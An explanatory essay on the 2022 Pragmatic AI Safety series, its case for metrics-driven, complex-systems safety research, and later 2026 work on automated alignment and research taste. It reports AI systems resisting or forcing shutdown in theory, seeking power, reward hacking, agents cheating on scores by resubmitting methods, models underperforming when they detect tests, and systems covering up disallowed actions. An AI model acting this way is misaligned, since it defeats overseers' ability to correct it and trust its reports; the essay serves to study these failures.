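# The Pragmatic AI Safety essay series (2022) and its case for complex-systems thinking in alignment research

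## What was the Pragmatic AI Safety series, and what did it ask for?

Pragmatic AI Safety (PAIS) is a series of five essays that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside published online in May and June 2022, and also their name for the research approach the essays set out. Both worked on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and they worried most about existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They thought that too few people were working on this risk and that the field's usual methods would keep the field from growing. So they asked their colleagues to adopt the working habits of mainstream machine learning, to stop making AI more capable in the name of safety, and to treat the companies, incentives and research culture around an AI system as part of the safety problem.

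Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Deep learning, the form behind nearly all recent progress, uses neural networks, which are made of many layers of simple calculations. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network until its outputs fit the examples. In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions, receives rewards, and learns to act in ways that maximize the total reward it can expect. Reinforcement learning programs often use deep networks to do this learning. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, Burden (2023) defines an aligned system a little more broadly, as one that behaves according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity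 as a whole.

### Authors, forums and posts

In the spring of 2022 Hendrycks was finishing a PhD in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. He had chosen AI to reduce existential risk, after also considering a career in trading and giving away the earnings. Machine learning researchers knew him for his technical work, which by his own list includes the GELU activation function (a small mathematical component of models such as BERT and GPT), a baseline method for spotting inputs unlike the training data, and tests of how well models perform when conditions change. He had picked deep learning for his doctorate when, by his account, most of the safety community was concentrating on reinforcement learning. Woodside was a third-year undergraduate at Yale who had taken leave to work with Hendrycks. He had previously held machine learning jobs at a startup and at NASA, and had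 interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research group at Berkeley.

They published on three connected websites. LessWrong is a discussion forum that grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and AI. The Alignment Forum is a smaller sister site for alignment researchers, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and many of them count AI among the most important causes. Posts also reach other sites in the group, sometimes by chance. Critch's *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety* appeared on the Alignment Forum and then LessWrong, but reached the EA Forum only because someone there came across it and copied it over with Critch's permission. Staff of AI companies and safety institutes wrote on these sites,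 as did academics, students and people with no affiliation.

In his *Opening Remarks* at a workshop meant to introduce machine learning researchers to alignment, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said the two fields asked related questions but had almost no contact until quite recently. Hendrycks and Woodside belonged to both fields, and they wrote the series for alignment researchers.

The first two posts came out together on 9 May 2022. One was a short introduction, and the other, *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field*, explained how machine learning research works in practice, covering where people publish, how large the subfields are, and why scored tests drive progress. *Complex Systems for AI Safety* followed later in May and described both AI systems and the research community as systems of many interacting parts. *Perform Tractable Research While Avoiding Capabilities Externalities* came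 out on 30 May and discussed how to choose research that can make a large difference without speeding up AI in general. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, published on 10 June, was a long annotated list of research problems.

In the introduction, the authors promised a sixth and final post of advice on doing research, but it does not seem to have appeared. The series index, *Pragmatic AI Safety*, lists only five posts, and the authors ended the fifth without mentioning another. They also named a companion paper as a supplement to the series. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) presents much of the same reasoning for academic readers and adds a worksheet on which researchers can explain how a paper bears on existential risk.

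### The field as the authors saw it

Pragmatic AI Safety began by arguing that progress in safety had not kept pace with progress in AI capabilities. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, was trained on two graphics processors. Ten years later, developers were training the leading models on thousands, and those models could answer bar exam questions, write code and explain jokes.

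They attributed part of the trouble to the older style of alignment research, which was mathematical and concerned hypothetical future systems. Burden traces this style to the 2000s, when Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others began to model advanced AI as a perfectly rational agent that maximises some measure of value. In one result that Burden describes, designers must decide how much such an agent should value being switched off, and no setting makes it simply let people correct it. If they set the value too low, the agent will resist. If they set it too high, the agent has a reason to make its overseers press the off switch. If they make it exactly indifferent, it has a reason to gamble, and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

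Hendrycks and Woodside called much of this older work pre-paradigmatic, a term from the history of science for a field whose members have not yet agreed on what to study or how. They thought the work had made little progress, and that deep learning was poorly suited to the exact mathematical descriptions some of these researchers wanted.

Hendrycks and Woodside soften this harsh verdict in their own essays. Theorists of that era also argued that an agent with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself and gather resources, because both help with almost anything. Hendrycks and Woodside used this argument to justify the first item on their list of open problems, making AI systems averse to gaining power. So they thought the theorists had found something, but doubted whether more theory of the same kind would produce methods that work on the networks people were actually building.

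The newer style of safety work came from established teams that had turned to deep learning systems. The authors liked its concreteness and quick experiments, but complained that many of its approaches blurred into ordinary capabilities research because they also made models better at most tasks, apparently because researchers lacked other options. They wrote that neither style took seriously the social side of the problem, meaning the pressures, rules and habits of the organisations that build AI.

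In *More Is Different for AI*, Jacob Steinhardt, one of Hendrycks's doctoral advisers, contrasts an "Engineering" view of machine learning risks with a "Philosophy" view. People with either view think AI systems with the wrong objectives are a serious and growing problem. Engineers believe this because of cases such as Facebook's recommendation system, and philosophers because of conceptual arguments like those in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Only the philosophers think humanity's existence could be at stake. In these terms, Hendrycks and Woodside held the Philosophy view of the danger but wanted to address it with Engineering methods.

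### The three pillars

The introduction rests the approach on three "pillars".

Hendrycks and Woodside named the first "ML research precedents". Machine learning researchers had colourised old photographs, predicted how proteins fold and beaten the best human poker players, all through a conference system that everyone, including Hendrycks and Woodside, considered flawed. The two attributed this success to several habits. Researchers divide a distant goal into small problems that keep its essential features, which the series calls microcosms, and many groups work on them at once. They measure each contribution objectively, have to persuade anonymous reviewers, and build reputations over years. The field also pursues a range of projects at once. Hendrycks and Woodside inferred that researchers who are good at adding arbitrary features to a model could add safety features too, provided that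 someone defined those features measurably.

A capabilities externality is an increase in a model's general abilities that safety research causes as a side effect. Under the pillar of minimal capabilities externalities, Hendrycks and Woodside proposed a general policy of keeping these side effects as small as possible and leaving general progress to the rest of the machine learning community, which was making plenty of it. Safety and general capabilities are hard to separate. A system with a better internal picture of the world is less likely to do damage by accident, but it is also more capable at nearly everything. A system that can look further ahead may avoid irreversible mistakes, but it may also make more ambitious plans. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore wanted researchers to show by measurement, rather than trust their intuition, that a method improves safety without also improving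 general capabilities.

The third pillar is the sociotechnical systems view, which means looking at a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives around it. Alignment researchers often test a proposal by asking how it would directly reduce a specific risk. Pragmatic AI Safety called this question well-intentioned but too narrow, because it leaves out causes that work indirectly, through feedback loops or in combination. The series borrowed a diagram from Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in complex technologies, in which the operation of a machine is one small part of a structure that includes management and government. It suggested that safety culture, the shared attitudes and habits towards safety in an organisation or field, was perhaps the most important factor. This was a practical reason to talk to the wider machine learning community, including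 researchers in China.

The pillars share a concern with the number of people doing the research. The introduction criticized pre-paradigmatic research because few people can join it, and research that advances capabilities because it becomes more dangerous as more people join. In the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, Hendrycks had commented on his earlier work and said he wanted more than a third of the machine learning research community to work on safety problems. The rest of the programme follows fairly naturally from that target. Thousands of newcomers need well-defined problems with scores attached, small side effects add up when thousands of people cause them, and recruiting a third of a scientific field requires changing its culture.

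### Complement or replacement?

Hendrycks and Woodside described PAIS as a complement to current approaches, not a replacement for them. Consistent with this, they argued in the third post that a research community should spread its effort over several lines of work, and in the fifth they declined to rank any single problem above all the others.

Other passages are harder to reconcile with an offer to work side by side. In the second post, they warned against "overtheorizing", compared mathematical approaches to deep learning with decades of failed attempts to treat computer vision as applied mathematics, and wrote that researchers must align themselves with the paradigm that will work and cannot bargain with it. They also suggested that new methods might soon make safety research built on reinforcement learning obsolete. The rule on capabilities externalities applies to other people's work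 as well, so a company safety team whose methods made its models more useful could not accept it without changing its own work.

Perhaps the fairest reading is that Pragmatic AI Safety used the word for people already in the field, not future entrants. It did not ask the existing theorists to stop. But if one style of research cannot take in many people and another should not, nearly all the growth goes to the remaining approach. After a few years, the older work would be a small part of the field, whether or not anyone had set out to replace it.

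### The academic predecessor

Much of the programme had already appeared in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a research agenda that Hendrycks wrote for the machine learning community with Nicholas Carlini of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI, and Steinhardt. It divided the work into four areas: robustness (withstanding hazards such as attacks and freak events), monitoring (detecting hazards), alignment (giving systems the right objectives) and external safety (using machine learning to reduce the dangers around AI systems, such as cyberattacks). Alignment is only one part of safety in this scheme, a narrower use of the word than on the forums. The paper also addressed institutions. It warned that competition pushes companies to cut corners, and cited Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashed twice within five months and killed 346 people.

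The paper, though, hardly discusses human extinction. It defines its subject as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", long-tail risks being rare events with extreme consequences. Hendrycks explained in the newsletter that he and his co-authors had deliberately avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's) because it was a non-starter for most academics. They had left existential risk implicit, hinted at it, or written "permanent catastrophe" instead. He preferred to win researchers over with interesting problems and professional prestige, and thought that arguments from alignment philosophy would not persuade them. He also accused his own side of "textbook territorialism" towards capable people who did not post on its forums or share its commitment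 to effective altruism.

Hendrycks and Woodside could discuss existential risk more openly with forum readers in 2022. They said at the start of the fifth post that much of the 2021 paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of it, and that they would now go through many of the same areas from that angle. The change of audience altered the emphasis considerably. Power-seeking gets part of a sentence in the 2021 paper, as one example of a goal that might emerge unintended, but has its own entry at the top of the list in the fifth post. The paper presents anomaly detection mainly as a way to warn human operators and catch malicious users. In the newsletter, Hendrycks also described it as an indispensable tool against AI systems that deceive people or go rogue.

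In a public newsletter, Hendrycks explained the choice to give two audiences different accounts of the same research, which makes it less evasive than it can look. A more practical worry, which the authors raised in the third post, is that research only indirectly connected to existential risk can drift away from it, especially when the people doing the work do not share the original motive. Recruiting people without stating that motive makes such drift more likely. The authors' answer was that researchers and funders who care about existential risk would have to stay involved and keep the work relevant. This leaves much of the responsibility with the same small community whose size had prompted the series.

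## Why should safety research copy the methods of machine learning?

Bringing thousands of machine learning researchers into safety work makes sense only if their methods suit the problem. In the second post, *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field*, Hendrycks and Woodside argued that they do, drawing mostly on the field's history. They argued that machine learning advances once someone turns a vague aim into a number, which researchers then raise by trial and error, with little help from theory.

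### Metrics and microcosms

A metric is a rule for scoring a system, such as the share of photographs it labels correctly, and a benchmark is a fixed test on which everyone reports the same metric. Hendrycks and Woodside valued them because researchers must reduce a problem to something manageable before they can write a metric for it, and because groups with quite different methods can compare their results directly. They also valued metrics that detect small improvements, because these let the work of many groups add up. They distrusted scores that depend on human opinion, since human judges are slow, expensive and inconsistent.

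Most important problems are too large to score directly, so researchers study microcosms of them. Hendrycks and Woodside compared this with testing a racing bicycle in a wind tunnel, where conditions are enough like those on a road for the results to be useful. Their main example was ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Researchers compete on it, though few care about classifying cats, because methods that do well on ImageNet tend to do well at other visual tasks, such as outlining objects, and because many standard parts of deep networks came out of work on image classification. The residual connection, for example, lets information skip some of a network's layers, and it later helped with text and speech as well.

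A microcosm is no use if it leaves out what makes the larger problem hard. Hendrycks and Woodside thought this was true of some gridworlds, toy environments in which a program moves around a small board. Researchers could check whether ImageNet was a good microcosm by trying the same model on the practical task and comparing the scores. A safety researcher who builds a microcosm of an AI takeover has no similar way to check it.

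A metric does not guarantee progress. Hendrycks and Woodside reported fairly slow progress on adversarial robustness (resisting inputs that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes), although researchers had measured it for years. They also described papers that only appear to show progress, for instance because the researchers report results on an easy dataset and leave out the harder one on which their method did badly.

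### Engineering with little theory

Hendrycks and Woodside used the history of computer vision as a warning. They remarked that someone who wants a robot to deliver the mail should not start with differential geometry. In the 1980s, researchers treated vision as applied mathematics and worked on geometry, probability and optimisation. Many extremely clever people worked this way for years without solving the problem, and then deep learning overtook their methods by using large collections of images and far more computing power.

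Pragmatic AI Safety placed deep learning closer to engineering than to natural science, because in engineering the invention often comes before the explanation. By the dates it gives, people had steam engines more than a century before thermodynamics. Theories of deep learning existed in 2022 but gave little guidance, and even informal rules kept breaking. For example, one way of measuring a network's error worked noticeably better than another for predicting pixels, but the advantage later disappeared. The most dependable pattern the series could offer was that bigger transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, perform better, and researchers had found that by measuring.

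If experts cannot explain why a method works even after seeing it work, they are unlikely to predict which new methods will work. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that running an experiment is nearly always faster than trying to predict its result, partly because so few ideas help at all. They thought the same would be true of safety research, so they expected little from work that relied on reasoning without experiments.

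### Creative destruction

When a field advances by trial and error, a new method can make years of work worthless. Hendrycks and Woodside called this creative destruction, and they called sudden episodes of it "tsunamis". Almost nothing from earlier work on language processing remained relevant after Google's language model BERT, and AlexNet had much the same effect on computer vision.

The Pragmatic AI Safety series asked the reader to imagine caring about AI safety in the late 2000s. It was very hard to think of a technique from that time that would still have been useful in 2022, but a dataset or a group of researchers might have lasted. If more people had worked on safety in 2009, universities would have had more safety professors in 2022, and those professors would have had students. Datasets, research communities and safety culture therefore looked like better uses of effort than any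 particular method.

The word "people" needs qualifying because, according to another part of the post, most leading researchers of the older methods never became leaders in deep learning. Their skills in statistics and optimisation did not carry over. A community that keeps training newcomers survives a sudden change in methods better than its individual experts do.

The claim about datasets has held up well. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) still used it to check that safety training had not damaged a model's general knowledge. But benchmarks become less useful when models solve them. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that its 2026 flagship scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and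 100% on ExploitBench. A benchmark that the best models have mastered can still show whether a small model has got worse, but it is of little use for comparing the best models with each other.

### What reviewers and citations measure

Hendrycks and Woodside admired machine learning's results more than its institutions. In 2014 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, split their review committee in two and had both halves review the same tenth of the submissions. Each half rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted. Random decisions would have made the figure 77.5%, because the conference accepted only about 22.5% of papers. The reviewers' decisions were therefore better than chance but still inconsistent. Hendrycks and Woodside took this as a reason to rely on the test of time over expert opinion, though they still thought anonymous review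 better than "trial by upvote", which is roughly how LessWrong works.

Pragmatic AI Safety also examines citations, which are extremely uneven. In its sample of 12 conferences, the top 1% of papers from 2016 received 52.7% of all citations to that year's papers, while the bottom half received 2.8%. The series later bases advice about strategy on this skew. To test whether success was luck, it compares citations to researchers' 2016–2017 papers with citations to their 2018–2020 papers. The researchers had all published their first lead-author paper at a top conference in 2015, so they had similar seniority. The correlation was 0.55 on a logarithmic scale, which means that a researcher's early record accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in the later one (0.55² ≈ 0.30).

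A correlation of 0.55 is enough to rule out pure luck, but it does not isolate talent. The post also discusses what sociologists call the Matthew effect, in which early success brings better students, more money and more readers, and these bring further success. This effect could account for a good deal of the correlation.

Citations are even harder to interpret as evidence about safety. They show that other researchers used a paper, but the two authors admitted that a paper's influence can differ from its value. Hendrycks had reviewed the NeurIPS 2021 papers by hand and classed about 2% as related to safety, so nearly everything in these statistics concerns other work. Citations can help a programme that wants to recruit machine learning researchers see whether a safety paper reached them. But a paper that wrongly convinced researchers a method was safe could also collect thousands of citations.

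Later researchers who tried to measure "research taste", the ability to pick good projects, ran into the same problem. *TastyBench* measured it by how quickly a paper gathers citations, but acknowledged that this was probably a flawed proxy. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tested whether AI models could anticipate what a research community would do next. It warned that matching the community's choices does not make a proposal better or worse.

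### The argument with Morgan Rogers

Morgan Rogers, commenting under the post, accepted that machine learning runs on metrics and that theory had done badly there. But Rogers thought this would matter for safety only if someone had good metrics for safe behaviour, and finding those was the problem. The post had used the question of why residual connections work as an example of one that theory cannot answer. Rogers replied that such questions need a theory, because people have to understand a network well enough to notice dangers that no benchmark covers, or to trust that there are none. Rogers added that the post repeatedly discussed influencing the machine learning community without suggesting any actions.

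Woodside replied on his own behalf, since Hendrycks had not reviewed the comment. He wrote that the post was about how the field learns things and that safety techniques would come later in the series. He argued that far more people had worked on capabilities than on safety, so capabilities research was the best available evidence about which approaches work on these systems, and mathematical proofs had mostly not worked. He granted that usable theory would be more "ironclad" than engineering, and that anyone who thinks engineering can never make AI safe should work on theory. But he did not share that view, and he saw no reason to expect theory to do better in safety than it had elsewhere.

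Rogers did not accept the inference. Theory had shaped machine learning systems for decades, and it lost that role because automated learning performed better. That leaves open whether people willing to give up some performance could build systems that theory explains. Rogers also said that theorists had often predicted failures before anyone saw them in real systems.

Some of this disagreement is a misunderstanding about the word "theory". Woodside meant proofs, while Rogers seems to have meant any reasoning about why a system behaves as it does. Theory has a poor record in Woodside's sense but a decent one in Rogers's, which includes the argument about power-seeking that the series relied on. Even adversarial examples, the altered images that fool image classifiers, surprised the researchers who found them by experiment in 2013. The complaint about action points was fair to this post but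 less so to the series, since two of the later posts consist largely of advice on what to work on.

Rogers had the stronger argument about metrics. Capabilities researchers can usually tell whether a program did its task, so their success shows what happens when good metrics are available, but not that good metrics for safety exist. Safety metrics were still a problem several years later. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah et al., 2026) analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three factors accounted for most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. The eight benchmarks therefore measure about three things, none of which is a tendency to seek power. A model may also do badly on purpose when it detects a test.

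Still, Rogers had no usable theory to replace the metrics, so Woodside could reasonably prefer a method with known weaknesses to one that did not yet exist.

### The forecast about reinforcement learning

Hendrycks and Woodside expected large models to transform reinforcement learning next, as they had already transformed work on language and images. In 2022 reinforcement learning was still unwieldy and needed careful tuning. If the change came, it would probably make obsolete the safety methods that researchers had built on reinforcement learning. Hendrycks and Woodside hedged this forecast, but concluded that safety work on deep learning was the safer choice in both the short and the long term.

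Reinforcement learning instead became one of the main ways of training language models. By early 2022, OpenAI had already used it to make a model follow instructions, rewarding the kinds of answers people preferred. ChatGPT made this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), famous that November. A larger change came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning model". OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through a problem at length in writing before answering.

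In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, and published the method it used to train it. The model attempts problems in mathematics and programming, a simple program checks the answer or runs the code, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. Its score on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. By 2026 OpenAI was crediting years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment for its flagship model.

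The forecast was partly right. Large models did transform reinforcement learning, and a 2022 specialist in game-playing agents would have had a lot to relearn. The post itself contains most of the explanation, in a list of views that its authors did not necessarily share. One view was that reinforcement learning was slow because it started from no prior knowledge, which pretraining could supply. Another was that AI might improve itself fastest in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers.

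Reinforcement learning methods remained more useful than Hendrycks and Woodside expected, though. DeepSeek's training algorithm is a simplified relative of PPO, which John Schulman, one of Hendrycks's co-authors on the 2021 agenda, published with colleagues in 2017. Old safety problems also persisted, including what researchers call reward hacking. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling to collect points instead of finishing the race. A decade later, Chen and colleagues tried to fix reward hacking, among other failures, in language models. A safety researcher who gave up reinforcement learning in 2022 because of this forecast would have left just before developers began using it on their strongest models.

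### When safety has a score

Chen and colleagues came close to directly testing the claim about metrics, using AI agents as the researchers. They chose ten alignment failures that already had public benchmarks, including reward hacking, deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of holding to the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents could see one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

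Their score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. For each benchmark this is

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

where the baseline is the untreated model's score and the optimum is a perfect one. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. Suppose a method closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another. The ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent could not succeed by fixing one symptom. The researchers also threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

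The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untreated model on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic's summary, agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while ideas from human researchers closed 20%. Other failures were harder. In experiments where Chen and colleagues compared the complete system with versions missing some parts, the complete system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap on sycophancy.

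The comparison with people is less impressive than it sounds. The 28 human researchers, all with experience in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to write down an idea and no chance to test and revise it. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, which favours lucky scores, and Chen and colleagues did not treat it as a direct contest. But because only the agents could try things out, the comparison illustrates rather well what Hendrycks and Woodside said about tinkering. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

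However, the improvement did not generalise when the agents worked on only one benchmark, so success depended on someone having built several good tests of the same failure. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

The approach may extend to stronger models. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, using simulated conversations in place of the public benchmarks. The resulting model scored 65% on their alignment measure, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic's agents worked for 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, on a different alignment problem with a clear score, and closed 97% of the gap. All of this work requires a failure that someone has already noticed and learned to measure.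 Chen and colleagues point out that the agents have no score to improve when a failure is new or rare.

### When it has none

Some safety questions concern systems that do not exist yet, so researchers have to judge a project before anyone can score it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well people and AI models do this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety research, and ten researchers in the field rated them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each proposal. When two researchers independently compared the same pair of proposals, they agreed on the better one 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

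Hendrycks and Woodside had called human evaluation noisy, but this result is worse than that of the NIPS committees, which did much better than chance. One reason may be that all the proposals came from the same model and had passed through the same filters, so they may have differed less than ordinary conference submissions. Some disagreements were trivial, and in 17% of cases one researcher had misread the text. But more careful reading would not remove the two largest causes, which were different expectations about how techniques or future AIs would behave (23%) and different views of how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty (21%).

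To get a usable benchmark, Baig and colleagues had researchers discuss their ratings in pairs, then kept only judgments made with strong confidence and a gap of at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals, on which they estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. The best AI model they tried, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others did about as well as guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error for each model is around ten percentage points. The selection also limits the benchmark by dropping many of the proposals that experts argue about, which are common in a field with few settled methods.

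When a research problem comes with a score, researchers can measure taste without asking experts for their opinions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed problem and measured how much computing their experiments needed to match a human expert's result. A model that matches it with half the computing counts as having twice the taste. The measure covers designing experiments and learning from them, but not choosing the problem.

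In November 2026, the LessWrong writer frmsaul called for many more safety benchmarks in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, so that AI could speed up safety work as it was speeding up capabilities. frmsaul quoted the same maxim about measurement and improvement that Hendrycks and Woodside had used in 2022, but thought people would still have to decide which metrics were worth raising, and doubted that anyone could easily score whether a safety technique would keep working on smarter models. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry that developers might hand these judgments to AI too. They argue that automated research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the AI agents involved is trying to deceive anyone.

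## What does it mean to call AI a complex system?

In *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, the third post in the series, Hendrycks and Woodside classed neural networks as complex systems, along with power grids, financial markets, insect colonies and brains. They thought neural networks were particularly prone to safety arguments that convince every reader and are still wrong. People mostly discover how complex systems fail by running them, they wrote, so safety researchers should study how other complex systems have behaved and not expect to reason their way to a flawless design.

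### Weaver's middle region

The Pragmatic AI Safety essays defined a complex system as one with many interacting parts whose collective behaviour nobody can explain by studying the parts separately. They added that such systems are too organised for statistics, much of which assumes that the things being counted are independent.

The mathematician Warren Weaver distinguished disorganised from organised complexity in *Science and Complexity* (1948). A physicist can calculate the path of one ball on a billiard table. Ten or fifteen balls are much harder to follow, but millions are manageable again because averages, such as the rate of collisions, obey statistical laws. Weaver called the case with millions of balls "disorganised complexity". He used "organised complexity" for problems between the two extremes, in which a fair number of factors depend on one another and an average hides what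 matters. His examples included what determines the price of wheat and why an evening primrose opens when it does.

Neural networks fit this middle region only in part, because statistics describes some of their behaviour very well. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's error in predicting text falls as a power of its size:

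L(N) = (C / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of adjustable values in the network and C is a constant. The formula holds as long as the model has enough data and training. Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the error by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, which is a cut of 16%. But the formula gives only an average over a great deal of text. Two models with the same average error could differ in whether they deceive people, and that is the sort of thing a safety researcher wants to know.

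People who know the field well disagree about what counts as a complex system. One speaker in a dialogue that Ammann (2023) published as *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)* suspected that complex-systems thinking is "usually a trap". A commenter on the dialogue said the first account of the field they had found that ruled anything out came from David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, the field's best-known research centre. Krakauer counts only systems that contain some encoding of the world they live in, as a genome or a brain does. He excludes hurricanes because they organise themselves but encode nothing, whereas Hendrycks and Woodside include weather in their list of complex systems. Neural networks qualify under either definition, and arguably fit Krakauer's better than most things.

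### Networks, companies and researchers

Hendrycks and Woodside applied the term "complex system" to the neural network, to the organisation that runs it and to the whole AI research community. These systems have very different parts. A company consists of people, who notice a new rule and may find a way around it, while an artificial neuron adds up its inputs and passes on a number. So evidence that companies resist control is not, by itself, evidence that neural networks do.

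For networks, the two authors listed seven features that deep learning shares with other complex systems:

- Distributed functions: a network stores partial concepts redundantly, spread across many neurons.
- Many weak, nonlinear connections: most connections have some effect, and outputs do not simply rise in proportion to inputs.
- Self-organisation: developers choose what to optimise, and training determines what ends up inside the network.
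- Adaptivity: some models pick up a task from a few examples, and others go on learning while in use.
- Feedback loops: a program may train against copies of itself, or on data from people whose behaviour it has already changed.
- Scalable structure: performance improves in a regular way as models grow.
- Emergent capabilities: larger models acquire abilities that nobody planned.

Some of these features contribute little to the argument. Nonlinear parts are also common in ordinary electronics, which engineers routinely analyse piece by piece. Distributed functions and emergent capabilities matter much more. If a network spreads each function over thousands of neurons, studying one neuron will reveal little, and if abilities appear without warning, tests on small models will miss them. Researchers have since disputed both features.

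### Lessons from a paediatrician

Most of the post's general lessons come from *The Systems Bible*, a humorous book of sayings about why organisations and machines go wrong. John Gall, an American paediatrician, first published it in the 1970s as *Systemantics*. Hendrycks and Woodside paired each saying they used with a conclusion about AI.

Two of the sayings concern goals. Gall wrote that systems develop their own goals as soon as they come into being, and Hendrycks and Woodside gave self-preservation and power-seeking as examples in AI. Gall also wrote that goals within a system come first. When an organisation divides its purpose among departments, a department may pursue its own part at the expense of the whole, or even take control of the company.

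Hendrycks and Woodside compared this with mesa-optimisation, a term Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019. Training searches for a version of the network that scores well. That version may itself be an optimiser, meaning a program that searches for ways to achieve some goal, and its goal need only match the developers' goal in the situations that came up in training. For example, a program trained on mazes in which the exit is always green may learn to look for exits or for green things, and its developers cannot tell which from its training score. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that systems theory had predicted this in general terms for decades.

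The resemblance is fairly loose. A department drifts because its staff have interests of their own, while the maze program goes wrong because two goals fitted the training data equally well. So a manager might change what the department gets rewarded for, whereas the developer should put some green objects away from the exit.

Gall also said that nobody can ordinarily predict from a complex system's structure how it will fail, and that people discover the crucial variables by accident. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that researchers will not find every way a network can fail by examining its design or thinking very hard about it at a whiteboard. They also concluded, as in their second post, that researchers will find the best methods by tinkering. Hendrycks kept this view in his later textbook on AI safety. In the *Conclusion* to its chapter on complex systems, he calls safety a "wicked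 problem" that needs continuing effort and changes of strategy, not a mathematical puzzle to be solved once.

An EA Forum commenter asked what use this was against a risk of extinction, since people must survive failures to learn from them. Hendrycks and Woodside had partly anticipated the question in the post, where they wrote that failures are inevitable but catastrophes are not. This distinction helps if early failures are small and resemble the later, larger ones. A system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to get away with misbehaving would give no such warning.

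Pragmatic AI Safety also borrowed a law from the software engineer Tom Gilb, that any system which depends on human reliability is unreliable. The series took this to mean that people may be too slow and error-prone to supervise advanced AI, and that other AI systems might have to help. Gilb's law is no reason to think the AI supervisors would be more reliable.

### Prediction or description?

Hendrycks and Woodside called complex systems a predictive model and "not just explanatory". Gall's book is weak support for that claim. He collected stories of systems that went wrong and did not count the ones that kept working, so his stories cannot show how often his laws hold. Some of the laws are also hard to test. One is that a system acquires a goal the instant it is created, which does not seem true of a spreadsheet. If "goal" covers any tendency at all, the law is true of every system and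 predicts nothing.

The saying about failures is more defensible if read narrowly, as a claim about predicting failures from a system's structure. No one has foreseen a large network's failures by reading its weights. Theorists did predict power-seeking long before any system was capable of it, but they reasoned from the incentives of an agent with a goal, not from the structure of a particular network.

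Hendrycks and Woodside make one falsifiable prediction in the post. They expected deception to become a better strategy for AI systems as they grew more capable, so that it might appear in large models without having existed in small ones. By December 2026, Lindsey (2026) was reporting in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. This supports the prediction but does not particularly support Gall, because Bostrom had described the same pattern in 2014 by asking what a rational agent would do. His example was an AI that cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong.

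To show that complex-systems theory adds something, researchers would need a case where it predicts one thing and a rival approach predicts another. Another commenter on Ammann's dialogue wanted to see several methods applied to one problem in the same computational environment, with a clear standard for which answer is better. Without such comparisons, Gall's sayings are most useful as questions to ask about a safety plan. For example, it is sensible to ask whether anyone has tested a plan at the scale where it will operate, even if the saying behind that question isn't a law.

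### Can anyone act on them?

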